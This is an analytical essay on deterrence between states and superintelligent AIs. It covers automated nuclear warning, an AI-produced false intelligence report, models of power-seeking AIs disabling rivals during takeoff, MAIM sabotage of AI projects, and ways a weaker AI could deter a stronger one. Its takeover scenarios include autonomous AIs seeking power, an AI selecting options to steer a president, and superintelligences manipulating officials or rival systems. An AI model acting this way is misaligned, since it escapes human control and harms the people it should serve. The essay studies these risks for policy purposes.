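Horowitz suggests that militaries will be careful because they want their systems to work, they test them strictly, and their leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He adds that algorithms might avoid mistakes that tired, angry or badly trained people make. He expects overconfidence to be most dangerous early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little and ignore a correct warning.

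The American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026, which killed more than 150 people, shows that slow human procedures can also fail. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and other sources who said that people, rather than AI, had probably put the site on a target list the military compiled over decades. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school that an internet search might have found. These sources were explaining the disaster after the fact, and nobody has shown that an AI would have prevented it.

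### Warnings that people misread

Accurate information may not be enough either. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could contribute to such a war while people remain nominally in charge. They describe a survey in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million.

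Each person had seen only one of the two strikes. When Slovic and his colleagues later showed people both, support for killing two million fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The larger strike made the smaller one look moderate, so an AI that chooses which options to show a president could influence the decision without lying. The respondents were ordinary citizens with no responsibility for the outcome, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

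In another example, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects hostile preparations. Countries also move launchers to protect them from attack, so a defensive measure by one side can start the cycle of fear in the other.

A recent incident shows how a machine error can reach military commanders. During the war with Iran in the spring, a false intelligence report prepared using AI circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, The Intercept, September 28, 2026) claims that the incident could have led to human extinction. The article draws on an earlier CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

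According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo, and it misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials took a closer look and called off the operation.

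CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), and the other coverage repeats it without independent confirmation. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". But nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding, and extinction would have required many further steps.

If the account is accurate, speed was only part of the problem, because the official format hid how weak the evidence was and a ship moves slowly enough for someone to check it. Experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* say the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

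Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't solve this. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire argues for using AI throughout nuclear warning and communications while leaving the launch decision to the president. In its 2022 policy, the United States went further and promised to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president as well. People were also in the loop during the ship incident, and for a while they believed the report.

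### Why a secure force can wait

The pre-emption threshold is another way to compare two mistakes. A side that waits when the alarm is real loses $b$ instead of $a$, while a side that strikes when the alarm is false loses $a$ unnecessarily.

| | Striking first costs 20 | Striking first costs 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from waiting if the attack is real | 80 | 5 |
| Loss from striking if the alarm is false | 20 | 95 |

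When an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, waiting adds an average loss of 40 in the left-hand case, while striking adds an average loss of 10 from the chance of a false alarm. In the right-hand case, waiting adds 2.5 and striking adds 47.5.

The rival's surviving forces make $a$ large, because they carry out the retaliation. A side's own secure forces reduce $b$, because an attack is less disastrous if it doesn't disarm the victim. Both changes raise the threshold. Horowitz likewise expects states confident in their second strike to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, although he argues for this rather than measuring it.

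Surviving weapons aren't enough for deterrence if the order to use them can't get through. A side that expects a cyberattack to cut its communications within a minute may feel it has to act within that minute, even if its submarines could stay hidden for months. Instead of automating retaliation, it could issue conditional orders in advance, as Britain does with its sealed letters.

### Delays and hotlines between machines

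In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less violent. An agreed delay before launch is one example. If the delay exists only in software, either machine could delete it instantly. A physical delay is easier to check. The rivals could store warheads away from their missiles, or pile so much earth on the silo doors that clearing it takes a day. If satellites would spot the digging within an hour, a cheater would gain at most an hour's head start. But in a crisis both sides might rush to clear their silos, and each would see the other preparing to launch. The arrangement is safest when both sides also have hidden forces that they don't need to launch quickly.

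Rivals could also limit how fast their automated systems respond to each other. If the systems in the alert example could raise their alert by only one level an hour, they would again take ten hours to reach the top. The market's five-second pause worked because the exchange imposed it on everyone. Without an enforcer, each side has to believe that the other will stop too, or that the other would gain little by cheating. Two superintelligences might be able to compare evidence in a few seconds, but officials who had to approve the next step would need hours.

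During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow, and the two governments set up a hotline the following year. Machines could exchange the same text almost instantly. Making a reassuring message believable would be harder, because a rival planning a surprise attack would send one too. After an accidental launch, a side could do something more convincing, such as sending its rival a code that destroys the missile in flight. The code would have to work on that missile alone, or the rival could use it to disarm the sender.

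A superintelligence could use a hotline with its rival to send malicious software, or arguments designed to manipulate the other system. Short messages in a fixed format would reduce this danger but would also limit how much evidence either side could share.

Humans have already tried some of the simpler measures. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, so that militaries could share information about the machines they deploy. Rivals ten light-minutes apart would depend even more on advance notice. They might require flight plans for anything that travels faster than a third of the speed of light, because neither could see a launch, ask about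 it and get an answer before the object arrived.

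## The dangerous period before both sides can retaliate

Hotlines and launch delays help only once two superintelligences can hurt each other. One of them will probably exist first, and if it can disable its rival before the rival can defend itself or retaliate, mutual deterrence never develops.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this period for autonomous AIs that seek power. Each AI goes through a takeoff, which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defense. Takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs, $T_T$, but the second AI starts later, by a lag $T_L$. An attack then takes $T_A$ to plan and carry out, and a defense takes $T_D$. The leader can attack at time $T_T + T_A$, and the laggard is safe from time $T_L + T_T + T_D$. The leader therefore prevails when

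$$T_A < T_L + T_D$$

A slower takeoff doesn't by itself help the laggard, because it delays the leader's attack and the laggard's defense equally. If the laggard builds its defense as fast as the leader builds its attack, it still loses because it started later.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as a bell curve. Their two examples have no units, but the table shows them in days, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

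| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Nearly 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

In the first case, the attack is ready an average of 57 days before the defense. In the second, the defense is ready 12 days before the attack.

Someone who can only guess which times are longer can still use the model to estimate the minimum chance that the leader prevails. The leader always prevails if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. In one example, a forecaster expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, which alone implies at least a 92% chance that the leader prevails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect defense to take longer than attack, because cyberattackers tend to have the advantage when both sides have invested little. More AI projects would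 shorten the lag, and sudden jumps in capability would lengthen it.

### When the leader has a choice

The simple model assumes that there are exactly two AIs, that each knows whether it is ahead, and that the leader always attacks. Dropping these assumptions mostly favors the AI that is behind.

A leader that can choose will compare the value of attacking its rival with that of leaving it alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60, and a failed attack at 55. It then attacks if its chance of success is above 11%. If retaliation and lost trade reduce the value of a failed attack to zero, that threshold rises to 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

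Letting the laggard attack as well changes little. Its attack works only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defense time, and the leader may strike while the laggard is still preparing.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rival has more reason to defend itself. Suppose an attack takes one month and a defense takes two, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind. If it is ahead, its attack succeeds. If it is behind, its rival has had time to finish a defense or to strike first. An attack therefore has at most a 50% chance of success.

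Additional rivals have a similar effect. An AI with a 90% chance of disabling each of five independent rivals has only a 59% chance of disabling them all, and any of the five might attack it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AIs less certain of their rivals' capabilities. This advice assumes that the AIs can't bargain. If they could, uncertainty about each other's strength could prevent a settlement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would help the trailing AI, because a leader that expects to keep growing stronger could accept concessions and attack later.

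In the model, a finished defense also works perfectly, so the course of takeoff doesn't affect the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the course of takeoff does matter. In his example, an AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, then three more to become a strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start would have a strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI drove most of its own improvement. If the outcome of an attack depends on relative ability, a leader that far ahead could overwhelm a defense that was ready in time.

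### A deterrent may take less time than a defense

In the model, an attack permanently disempowers any rival without a defense, so a defeated rival never retaliates. But a laggard that can't protect itself may still be able to hurt its attacker. If it can build a means of retaliation in time $T_R$, it has a deterrent before the leader can attack when

$$T_L + T_R < T_A$$

Suppose the laggard finishes its takeoff 15 days after the leader, and that after its own takeoff each side needs 30 days to prepare an attack, 40 to build a defense and 5 to build a means of retaliation. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack on day 30. The laggard's defense won't be ready until day 55, but it can retaliate from day 20. If the standard deviation is three days for both the lag and the attack time, and one day for the retaliation time, there is a 99% chance that the laggard will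 be able to retaliate before the leader can attack.

Hiding malicious code in the leader's power supply might be quick, for example, while securing every computer the laggard depends on could take much longer. The laggard would still have to show the leader that it could retaliate, and in this example it would have about ten days to do so.

Retaliation doesn't help if the laggard trails the leader by more time than an attack takes. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes six, the leader strikes before the laggard has finished its takeoff. The laggard's side could then retaliate only with weapons it already had.

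### A race in which catastrophe deters nobody

States may start taking risks long before either has a superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models two states that are already racing to deploy AGI. Let $V$ be the value of AGI to the winner, $p$ the chance that it does what its owner wants, $D$ the loss to each state if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect

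$$\text{Leader: } pV-(1-p)D-I \qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-p)D$$

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys first if $V$ is above $I/p$, however large $D$ is.

In the nuclear formula from the beginning, by contrast, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage from retaliation. If the fixed cost is negligible, that prize is a ninth of the damage when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and equal to the damage when the chance is 50%. With the fixed cost at 1, the two thresholds compare as follows:

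| Chance of success | Loss from failure | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 112 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |

Deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if the prize is above $(I+(1-p)D)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of success, $D$ is the possible loss and $I$ is the investment. A state may still deploy first for a smaller prize if it expects to lose more by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the suicide region. With a 90% chance of success, a possible loss of 100 and an investment of 1, the region runs from 1.1 to about 12. If the prize is 5, the state deploys because it expects to lose 6.5 by deploying first and 10 by letting the rival deploy.

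A state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it will deploy first even if there is no prize.

Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND reached a more hopeful result, that both states can hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND analysis considers states deciding whether to start a race, while he considers states already in one.

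### Could the loser still strike back?

Tan's assumption that the loser can't retaliate rests on what he expects AGI to be able to do, and the model can't test it. Suppose instead that the loser has a probability $r$ of being able to do damage $R$ to a winner whose AI works as intended. The prize needed to justify deploying first becomes

$$\frac{I}{p} + rR$$

With $p$ at 90% and $R$ at 100, even a 10% chance of retaliation raises the prize from 1.1 to 11, and a 50% chance raises it to 51. Retaliation doesn't cancel out as the shared catastrophe does, because it harms the winner in particular.

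The threat of a second strike can stop the race to deploy superintelligence only if the loser would retaliate against the deployment itself, which is hard to believe if its rival has only switched on a computer. The threat is more believable if the winner then tries to disarm or conquer the loser, so it would probably do more to restrain the winner after deployment than to stop the race.

Tan's own remedies change the same comparison. One is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification. To make the leader as cautious as someone concerned for both states, the deposit would have to be twice $D$, which he admits no state could afford if $D$ is a global catastrophe. The other is sharing the prize. With $p$ at 90%, $D$ at 100 and $I$ at 1, the loser's guaranteed share would have to be about 48% to have the same effect.

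Inspections would help early on, because a state can take more care if it knows its rival is years behind. But they might also cause a rush at the end, when the slower state learns that it is about to lose.

### Preventive war

A state that expects to lose the race could also attack before the leader finishes. This would be a preventive war, which a state fights because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent.

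Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war, whoever wins. The weaker state has a 50% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance once its rival has a superintelligence. Fighting is worth 30 to it now but would be worth minus 10 later, so the rival could then take everything without a war. The weaker state prefers to fight now unless its rival can convincingly promise to leave it at least 30. If nuclear retaliation would raise the weaker state's losses in a war to 60, fighting now is also worth minus 10, and it has no reason to attack. Nuclear weapons can therefore protect the rival from a preventive war as well as protecting the weaker state from conquest.

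According to *Against racing to AGI*, preventive war is especially plausible if the leader can't make such a promise believable. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. But Delaney doubts that the country would restrict itself so thoroughly.

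The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union, although some prominent people called for a preventive war. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A state with a superintelligence might be more confident of victory than the United States was.

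### Sabotage instead of war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threatened states to begin with sabotage. In their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state warns its rivals that it will disable any AI project that seems likely to dominate it. The methods range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data center. They want states to agree on how sabotage would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and let rivals verify what happens inside them.

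The name recalls mutually assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems close to giving one state dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main target | What the attacker values | The AI project |
| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can observe and damage |
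| Need to identify the other side | The victim must know whom to punish | The saboteur can stay anonymous |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can verify a better arrangement |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because a state has less reason to start a project that its rivals will probably wreck.

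The threat of sabotage alone may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. If a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, it is worth attempting unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of stopping it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or suffers sabotage, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Sabotage could also steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

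### Seeing the danger in time

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would often misjudge how far their rivals had come. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Research may also move too fast to follow or be spread over many sites, and states can plant false information. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal the means to build it, so the rival may treat spying as an attack.

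Suppose 5% of suspicious AI projects are real attempts at dominance. If intelligence agencies recognize 90% of those and wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the others, only about a third of their alarms are real. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless projects. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that AI companies have weak security, that the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide easily, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Their reply is convincing about the cause of the fear, but a policy that makes sabotage more acceptable could make mistaken sabotage more common. Arnold points out that some of the proposed verification tools don't exist yet. Inspectors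 would also struggle to learn what an AI is doing when its owner doesn't know, as in the 2026 breaches involving OpenAI's agents.

### Where to draw the line

An AI project can become dangerous gradually, without any event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with MAD on seven points, including clear red lines, and finds that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are in doubt. A state could exploit the lack of a clear red line by adding computing power in small steps. Ten increases of 10% would multiply its computing power by about 2.6, although no single increase would look like a reason for war.

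Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation of AI without human involvement. They argue that a vague line can also deter. The United States, for example, has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Minor sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

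The line also has to leave enough time to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats it as a key assumption that states can detect and stop a certain level of progress before it leads to superintelligence. Suppose a rival needs 70 days: 30 to detect a recursion, 20 to decide what to do and 20 to carry out the sabotage. It can stop a recursion that would take 90 days to produce a superintelligence, but not one that would take 14.

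David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time but would also cover more ordinary research, so states would find it harder to justify attacking a project that crossed it.

### Would sabotage lead to war?

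A state might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk a nuclear war. A missile strike on a data center would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

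Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance has already threatened its rivals' survival, so sabotage can be proportionate self-defense. They expect attitudes to change as governments recognize the stakes, and they want sabotage to start with small steps that leave time to negotiate. But the target has to see the sabotage as limited, and the sabotaged data centers may also run systems for hospitals, banks and the military.

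Delaney estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%, so the result is only a rough guide to his opinion.

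Hendrycks and his coauthors aim to prevent any state from gaining a decisive lead. Some measures that would serve this goal conflict with ordinary security. For someone who prefers MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists the option of giving AI projects less than the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and stop them without missiles.

### Do existing nuclear arsenals buy enough time?

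A laggard with nuclear weapons already has a deterrent when the race begins. It is safe from disarmament as long as the leader needs more time to neutralize those weapons than the laggard needs to catch up.

Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear-armed laggard. The laggard could keep its command systems off the internet, and an attack by tiny drones on its launchers would probably miss some, which might leave it dozens of warheads. Pimpale estimated that the submarine-tracking network alone would take two to four years. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in AI up to 2025. If that lag held and disarming China took two years, China would reach the AI capability the United States started with 18 months before the disarming was complete.

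The same lag can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast AI improves. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if AI doubles in capability every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. *Against racing to AGI* argues that dominance may require a large gap, and that such a gap is hard to maintain while rivals can steal the leader's models.

The laggard's nuclear arsenal also protects the laggard itself better than it protects its AI project. The leader could quietly sabotage the laggard's data centers, and the laggard might hesitate to start a nuclear war over them. It would then never catch up, and the leader would have as long as it needed to find a way around the laggard's warheads.

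A nuclear arsenal is probably most useful against an autonomous superintelligence early on, while the AI still depends on large data centers and the public power supply. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set AI development back by years. This threat would weaken once the AI had protected its hardware or moved copies of itself elsewhere.

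A nuclear arsenal would probably give the laggard enough time to catch up if it was only months behind and the leader needed years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors to disarm it. The arsenal might not give enough time if the leader could disable the laggard's command systems through software alone. A state with many warheads but little AI of its own would gain only a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

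## How a weaker superintelligence could deter a stronger one

A superintelligence that has fallen behind may still be safe if the leader would lose more than it gained by conquering it. France built its nuclear force on this idea in the 1960s. Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general and the force's main theorist, argued that France didn't need to match the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union might accept losing 20 million people and a third of its industry to destroy the United States, but not to destroy France. *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (Peet, 1964) gives the rule as "the lesser the prize, the smaller the dissuasive force needed to defend it."

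### French and Chinese minimum deterrence

Minimum deterrence means relying on a force just large enough to make an attacker lose more than it would gain. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* credits Gallois with the French version, deterrence of the strong by the weak. Gallois suggested that if Hungary had been able to inflict "three Hiroshimas" on the Soviet Union in 1956, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of crushing the uprising. But Moscow stood to lose more than control of Hungary, because a successful revolt might have spread to its other satellites.

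France still follows much of this doctrine. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the country rejects parity with other arsenals and relies on the threat of damage far out of proportion to an attacker's gains. It cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads in 2008. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. The ministry's reasons for the increase include future improvements in missile defenses. The minimum arsenal needed for deterrence therefore depends on the attacker's technology as well as on what it stands to gain, and a superintelligent attacker might raise that minimum quickly.

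China has relied on even less, counting on its rivals' doubt that they could destroy all its nuclear weapons. It first tested a bomb in 1964 but remained vulnerable to a first strike for more than three decades, which Fravel and Medeiros attribute partly to its leaders' beliefs about what deterrence required. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured".

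That doubt has to be large enough to deter an attack. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, even though China already had the bomb. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* dates the superpowers' belief in Chinese retaliation to the mid-1970s, when China deployed the DF-3 missile. China's own leaders weren't confident in it until the mid-1980s. Nobody knows whether anyone would have attacked China without its small nuclear force, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the force was sufficient.

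In a November 2025 white paper published by China Daily, China still promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and probably the fastest-growing arsenal in the world. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that, according to American intelligence, a third of the silos at China's new bases contain missiles. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to expand its force or to launch on warning.

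### Conquering a tenth of the world

The earlier attack condition, $p(1-r) > s$, expresses Gallois's rule numerically. Suppose a leader that values resources linearly holds 90% of them and is certain to win a war. Peace is worth 0.9 to it and war is worth $1-r$, where $r$ is the fraction of all resources that retaliation would destroy. To deter such a leader, the weaker side has to threaten to destroy as much as it owns, which is a tenth of the total here and would be half if the two sides had equal resources.

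The leader's caution further helps the weaker side. Suppose retaliation would either destroy everything or fail completely. A leader with linear utility holds back if the chance of ruin is at least 10%. That threshold falls to 5% for a leader with the square-root utility described earlier, and to less than 0.01% for one with bounded utility.

### Why the arithmetic flatters the weaker side

A small force is easier to destroy completely. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a first strike does this, and suppose the leader wins the war either way. If the weaker side owns a share $w$, its threat works only when

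$$(1-\pi)\,r \ge w$$

| Chance that the strike destroys the whole force | Damage needed if the weaker side owns 10% | Damage needed if it owns 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 99% | Impossible | 100% |

The stronger side can also fire more shots at each target. Suppose the weaker side has 100 weapons and each shot independently has a 50% chance of destroying its target. An attacker that fires one shot at each weapon leaves 50 on average, while one that fires nine at each leaves about 0.2. A weak power therefore depends even more than a strong one on hiding its weapons. Hiding on land may be getting harder. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues from recent attacks on Iran's missile forces that China's mobile launchers could be much less survivable than policymakers expect.

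The leader may also recover from the damage. If its industry doubles every year, it replaces a 10% loss in less than two months but permanently keeps what it conquered. If it values outcomes 5% less for each year of waiting, conquering the last tenth of all resources would remain worthwhile unless it lost about 76% of the total in doing so. Since governments can't replace their citizens, a nuclear arsenal gives a weak state more protection against another state than against an autonomous superintelligence.

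Finally, the leader may fear that the weaker side will catch up. If the weaker side's economy doubles every year and the leader's doubles every two years, a rival with 10% of resources catches up in a little over six years. A leader that expects to end up with half of all resources gains the other half by attacking now, so retaliation would have to destroy half of everything to deter the attack.

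### A gap in intelligence

A stronger superintelligence with more wealth can buy more sensors and interceptors, but one that is much more intelligent might find a way to make its rival's retaliation fail altogether. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that deterrence requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power, and they doubt that humanity could deter vastly more powerful AIs. They add that AIs aligned with human values might be less capable than unaligned ones, which would weaken the aligned AIs' bargaining position.

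Greater intelligence is less of an advantage in simple contests. A careful child can force a draw against a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe but would lose to it at chess. The weaker side should therefore prefer threats that take little intelligence to carry out and leave the stronger side few possible replies.

| Threat | Intelligence needed to carry it out | How the leader might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
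| Missiles on a submarine at sea | Little | Find the submarine, block its orders or stop the missiles |
| A simple automatic trigger | Little | Stay just short of whatever sets it off |
| Publishing AI designs stolen from the leader | Little | Make the designs useless to others |
| Malicious code hidden in the leader's power grid | A great deal | Find and remove the code |
| Outmaneuvering the leader in a crisis | A great deal | Plan further ahead |

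Simple weapons still depend on complicated organizations. The stronger superintelligence might bribe an engineer, corrupt the software that designs the missiles, or deceive the officers who would launch them. The weaker side can protect some decisions by making them at random. It can also build its weapons well before it needs them, when the gap in intelligence may be smaller.

Agreements also become riskier for the weaker side. The leader may understand the weaker side's code but not vice versa, and a jointly designed successor could contain a flaw that only the leader noticed. The weaker side would be safer with treaties it can check by counting physical objects.

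The United States lost in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite having far better technology, as Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours. These wars show that determined people can offset a gap in technology, but they are weaker evidence about a gap in intelligence, because the two sides were equally intelligent.

### Demands too small to fight over

The stronger side might get most of what it wants without attacking. It could demand 5% of the weaker side's resources, wait, and then demand 5% of the remainder. After 14 such demands, the weaker side would have less than half of what it started with. Each time, the weaker side would lose 5% of what it has left by giving way, while total retaliation would start a war in which it loses everything. The stronger side can see this, so it has little reason to believe a threat of total retaliation.

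The leader could also apply pressure that it can deny. Suppose both economies would double every year, but sabotage disguised as accidents and bad luck holds the weaker side's growth to 90% a year. After ten years, its share of their combined output would fall from 10% to about 6%, even though no single incident would be worth a war.

The stronger superintelligence could also persuade the people who would order the retaliation not to do so. Gallois treated a threat's credibility as the military means multiplied by the will to use them, so it is zero if either is zero. If retaliation would destroy half of all resources but the stronger superintelligence sees only a 10% chance that its rival would order it, the expected loss is 5% of resources, which is too little to protect a rival that holds 10%.

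A persuasive rival AI could weaken officials' will to resist by convincing them that resistance is hopeless, that the latest demand is reasonable, or that their own AI adviser is unreliable. The adviser could check the rival's claims, but it might not notice when true claims have been selected to mislead. Officials could refuse to listen at all, but they would then miss genuine offers too. An autonomous superintelligence has no officials to persuade, but a more intelligent rival might find arguments or inputs that manipulate it directly.

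States have had little success with milder versions of this, though none had superhuman persuasion. Winter-Levy calls their record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents through sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

### Graduated threats

NATO faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. According to Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence*, a threat has to be proportional to what is at stake, or an opponent can work around it. NATO officially adopted flexible response, a wider range of possible responses, in 1967. Small states without nuclear weapons are even more exposed. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies doubts that the prospect of insurgency would stop an aggressor from occupying a country bit by bit. It wants such states to have weapons that put the aggressor itself at greater risk.

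France uses conventional forces to stop rivals from getting around its nuclear deterrent with attacks below the nuclear threshold. If an enemy still misjudged France's vital interests, France might carry out a nuclear warning strike, which its doctrine says it would not repeat. It also keeps the limits of those interests vague.

A weaker superintelligence could retaliate for losing 0.5% of the world's resources by destroying a data center of similar value. This threat is more credible than a threat of total retaliation. But the stronger superintelligence could respond with a larger attack, and each strike might expose part of the weaker one's hidden reserve.

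The weaker side could instead raise the risk of a war that neither side wants, as in Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. Suppose the weaker side has 10% of all resources and would lose everything in a war, and the leader demands 0.5%. The weaker side will accept up to a 5% risk of war rather than give way. If its retaliation would destroy 30% of all resources, the leader would finish the war with 70% instead of 90%, so the leader will accept only a 2.5% risk to gain the same 0.5% and should back down first.

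If retaliation would destroy only 15%, the leader will accept a 10% risk and the weaker side should back down. At 20%, the two sides are equally willing to take risks. To resist small demands this way, the weaker side has to threaten to destroy more than twice as much as it owns, whereas Gallois's rule requires it to threaten only as much as it owns.

A vague red line also creates risk. If the leader thinks each demand has a 5% chance of starting a war that would cost it 20 percentage points, its expected loss from each demand is one point, so a demand for half a point isn't worth making. But the leader may lower its estimate of that risk each time it makes a demand and no war follows.

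### Coalitions of weaker powers

Suppose a leader holds 60% of all resources, and each of four rivals holds 10% and could destroy 8% in retaliation. A rival can't deter the leader on its own, because the leader would gain 10 points by conquering it and lose only 8. If the leader thinks each of the other three has even a 10% chance of joining the retaliation, its expected loss rises to 10.4 points, which is more than it would gain.

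The alliance works less well if the leader can attack all four members at once, because it would then gain 40 points and lose 32. Destroying four separate forces before they can respond is harder than destroying one, but if each force is too weak relative to its owner's size, combining them doesn't fix that.

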